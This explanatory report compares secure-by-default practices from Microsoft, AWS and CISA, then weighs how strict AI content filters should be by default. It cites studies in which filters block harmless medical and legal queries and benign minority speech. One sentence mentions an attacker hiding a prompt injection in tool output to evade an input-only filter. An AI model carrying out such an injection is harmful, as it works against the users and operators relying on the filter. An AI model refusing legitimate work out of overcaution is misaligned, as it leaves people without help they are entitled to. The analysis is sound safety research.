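Attackers reacted before most users had the block. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the email security company Proofpoint, reports that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Proofpoint attributes the drop to Microsoft's announcements. Over the same period, campaigns that used Windows shortcuts or container files, which bundle other files together, rose by nearly 175%. A document inside a container can lack the mark Office uses to identify files from the internet, so the block may not apply to it.

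These figures count attacks, not infected computers, so they can't show whether users became safer. They suggest that a strict default for one route pushes attackers towards others. An attacker could similarly hide a prompt injection in a tool's output if the filter scans only what users type. People who come across a harmful answer by accident don't adapt this way, so a strict default could protect them for longer.

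### Amazon's storage buckets

Companies that use Amazon's cloud keep files in containers called buckets. Buckets have always been private by default, but a customer could make one public by mistake. In 2018 Amazon added a setting, Block Public Access, that rejects attempts to make a bucket public.

The setting was on from the start for buckets created in Amazon's web console, but not for those created with code. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) announced in December 2022 that the setting would soon be on for all new buckets. The change began on April 5, 2023, according to AWS (2023), and had reached every region by April 27. Until then, the default had depended for more than four years on which tool the customer used. A vendor that tightened an AI filter only in its web console would likewise miss developers who work in code.

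AWS's *Heads-Up* explains how to remove the block but gives no figures on leaks, and no later results appear to be public. Amazon didn't change existing buckets, so a leak from an old bucket wouldn't show that the new default had failed. Amazon could measure the effect by comparing buckets customers created with code just before and after the change.

### Loosening guides

Hardening guides, like ServiceNow's, tell customers which settings to tighten. In *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), the US agency CISA and partners from 12 other countries proposed that vendors instead ship the safe setting and write a "loosening guide" that explains which changes customers should make and the risks of each. The customer's senior executives would then weigh those risks against other business needs. The proposal also covers makers of AI systems, but it isn't binding.

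CISA argues that many organisations don't know hardening guides exist, and that some guides are hard to find or assume expert knowledge. Hardening guides can also show attackers where a product is weak. A loosening guide is more likely to reach the person who needs it, because someone whose work the filter has just blocked has a reason to look for instructions.

CISA also suggests repeated alerts while a product is in an unsafe state, like the chime for an unfastened seat belt. It suggests ready-made templates for different levels of risk, which Microsoft's preset email policies resemble. CISA says that after an attack, a vendor should explain whether a feature the customer hadn't enabled would have prevented it, and consider making that feature the default.

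Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) still lists "secure by default" among its principles, although the phishing threshold starts at level 1.

A page about AI filters shows what a loosening guide would change. The right-hand column is an invented rewrite. Microsoft's guided setup for agents in Foundry includes a question about whether an agent is for the public or for internal teams.

| Microsoft's description of the "internal teams" option | The same option in a loosening guide |
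|---|---|
| "applies lighter controls appropriate for trusted, authenticated users" | Your agent starts with the controls for public users. If they block legitimate work, you can lighten them for internal teams. Employees may then see more harmful responses, and someone with a stolen account will find it easier to get around the model's safeguards. Read a sample of blocked messages first, and restore the stricter controls before you open the agent to the public. |

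Microsoft's version has no gap between setting and recommendation, because it recommends the lighter controls for internal teams. But it gives the reason for loosening the controls and not the risk. A good guide would also give the error rates at both levels, which only Microsoft could easily supply.

### Other ways to make the choice

A vendor could set no default and require customers to pick a level during setup. The choice then falls to whoever does the setup, often a developer. In the organ donation experiment, people who had to choose agreed to donate almost as often as those under the opt-out default. But many people already have a view on donating their own organs, while a developer with no view on filter levels may pick whichever option lets them finish setup fastest.

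Foundry's guided setup asks easier questions, such as whether the agent will receive uploaded files or can send emails. Microsoft uses the answers to recommend controls. For example, it adds Spotlighting, which is otherwise off by default, if the agent calls external tools. Microsoft therefore in effect chooses the strictness, unless the developer edits its recommendations. The setup is optional, so the customers who most need it may never open it. The answers can also go out of date, for instance if a company releases an internal agent to the public without answering the questions again.

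That setup also varies the default by use. A vendor could instead vary it by age, with a stricter filter for children than for adults. The vendor writes the rule, but whoever states the user's age determines which filter applies. Children can claim to be older, and checking their claims may mean collecting personal data from adults too. Sellers can also get the age wrong, as many did with the age ranges for AI toys on Amazon.

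Large customers can set a minimum for all their projects. Microsoft says an administrator with the right role can create a guardrail policy in Foundry that covers every model deployment in an Azure subscription or a smaller group. Most developers can't create these policies but can see whether their own deployments comply. This moves the choice to a central team, which is likely to know more about security and less about each application.

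The minimum may also be weaker than it sounds. Microsoft describes how to find a deployment that violates the policy and correct it with a "Fix now" button, but not how Azure would stop that deployment from running before it is fixed. Administrators can exempt deployments used for testing, and an exemption could easily outlast the test. There is also no minimum by default, because the customer has to create the policy.

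The last alternative is to start in log-only mode and announce a date for blocking. Microsoft did this in November 2023 with a set of Conditional Access policies. Customers had 90 days to review the logs and change or disable the policies before Microsoft turned them on. Gupta (2024), in *Auto rollout of Conditional Access policies in Microsoft Entra ID*, reported that the log-only versions had reached the accounts of more than 500,000 organisations. ServiceNow's 2026 change, by contrast, turned on logging for offensive content without setting a date for blocking.

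When a vendor sets a date for switching customers to the stricter setting, the vendor makes the choice and customers get a chance to object. If nobody reads the logs before then, the false positives will all begin unexpectedly on that date. Vendors could reduce that risk by starting with customers whose logs contain few flags, much as Microsoft introduced its sign-in package first to the customers it suited best.

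For most AI filters, switching to the stricter setting on a set date looks like the best of these options, because it gives customers evidence about their own traffic and doesn't depend on anyone remembering to act. It is less suitable for a product like Kumma, where 90 days of logging would mean 90 days of harmful conversations with children.

### What strict filters block by mistake

Unlike the sign-in and storage protections, AI filters have to classify text by its meaning, and their mistakes can affect people with good reasons to discuss difficult subjects.

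In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on 1,000 harmless clinical questions and 1,100 dangerous ones. Three caught about 95% or more of the dangerous questions but blocked 3.8% to 7.4% of the harmless ones. One blocked question asked which drugs relieve a dying patient's breathing difficulties. The fourth filter, OpenAI's moderation service, blocked only 0.2% of the harmless questions but missed more than half of the dangerous ones.

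Li and colleagues also put a filter in front of a model that already handled dangerous questions well. Unsafe responses fell from 1.6% to 0.1%. But the safe helpfulness score, which measures whether a response offers a safe alternative, fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100, because the filter mostly just blocked the question. This supports Google's argument that a safe model needs a filter less, at least for this model and these questions.

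Filters can also interfere with ordinary hospital work. In *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record*, researchers used a model on Azure to find out from emergency department notes whether patients had been in prison. Azure's content filter blocked three of the 200 notes.

There is less evidence on legal text. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested filters that were allowed to block only 1% of harmless prompts. Under that limit, Llama Guard 3 caught 36.9% of harmful legal prompts and 21.4% of harmful medical ones. A law firm using this filter with the same limit would therefore miss most harmful prompts.

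Some evidence also supports the worry about minority speech. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested general-purpose models as moderators. One flagged 85% of harmless content. It also flagged a sentence describing coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that three filters' flags correlate with a list of blocked words, and cites earlier work showing that such lists suppress harmless text by queer people and sex educators. The correlation doesn't prove that the filters suppress the same text, and Hu doesn't report error rates by group.

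Loose filters can hurt minorities too. A model that rarely raised false alarms in Hu's test let through a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. The four dedicated filters Hu tested all raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but two of them missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful content.

These tests use many deliberately difficult examples, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary use. In the tests of *PGuard*, most versions blocked 13.6% to 15.4% of harmless queries written to look suspicious, but only about 4% to 5% of ordinary text queries and less than 1% of ordinary queries with images. A hospital's traffic may be closer to the difficult examples than a shop's, so a strict default that suits a shop could block too many of a hospital's harmless queries.

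Frustrated customers may then switch the filter off. In the earlier chatbot example, the strict threshold misses 50 harmful requests, the middle one misses 200, and without a filter all 1,000 get through. If a strict default led more than about 16% of customers to turn the filter off, more harmful requests would get through than if everyone kept a middle default. Up to 20% of new customers turned off Microsoft's sign-in package, so 16% is plausible, though customers may react quite differently to a content filter.

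Vendors can make this less likely by making a small change easier than a drastic one. When a filter blocks something, the product could offer an administrator the option to loosen only that category by one level. Azure already does part of this by requiring approval only to turn off the four main filters.
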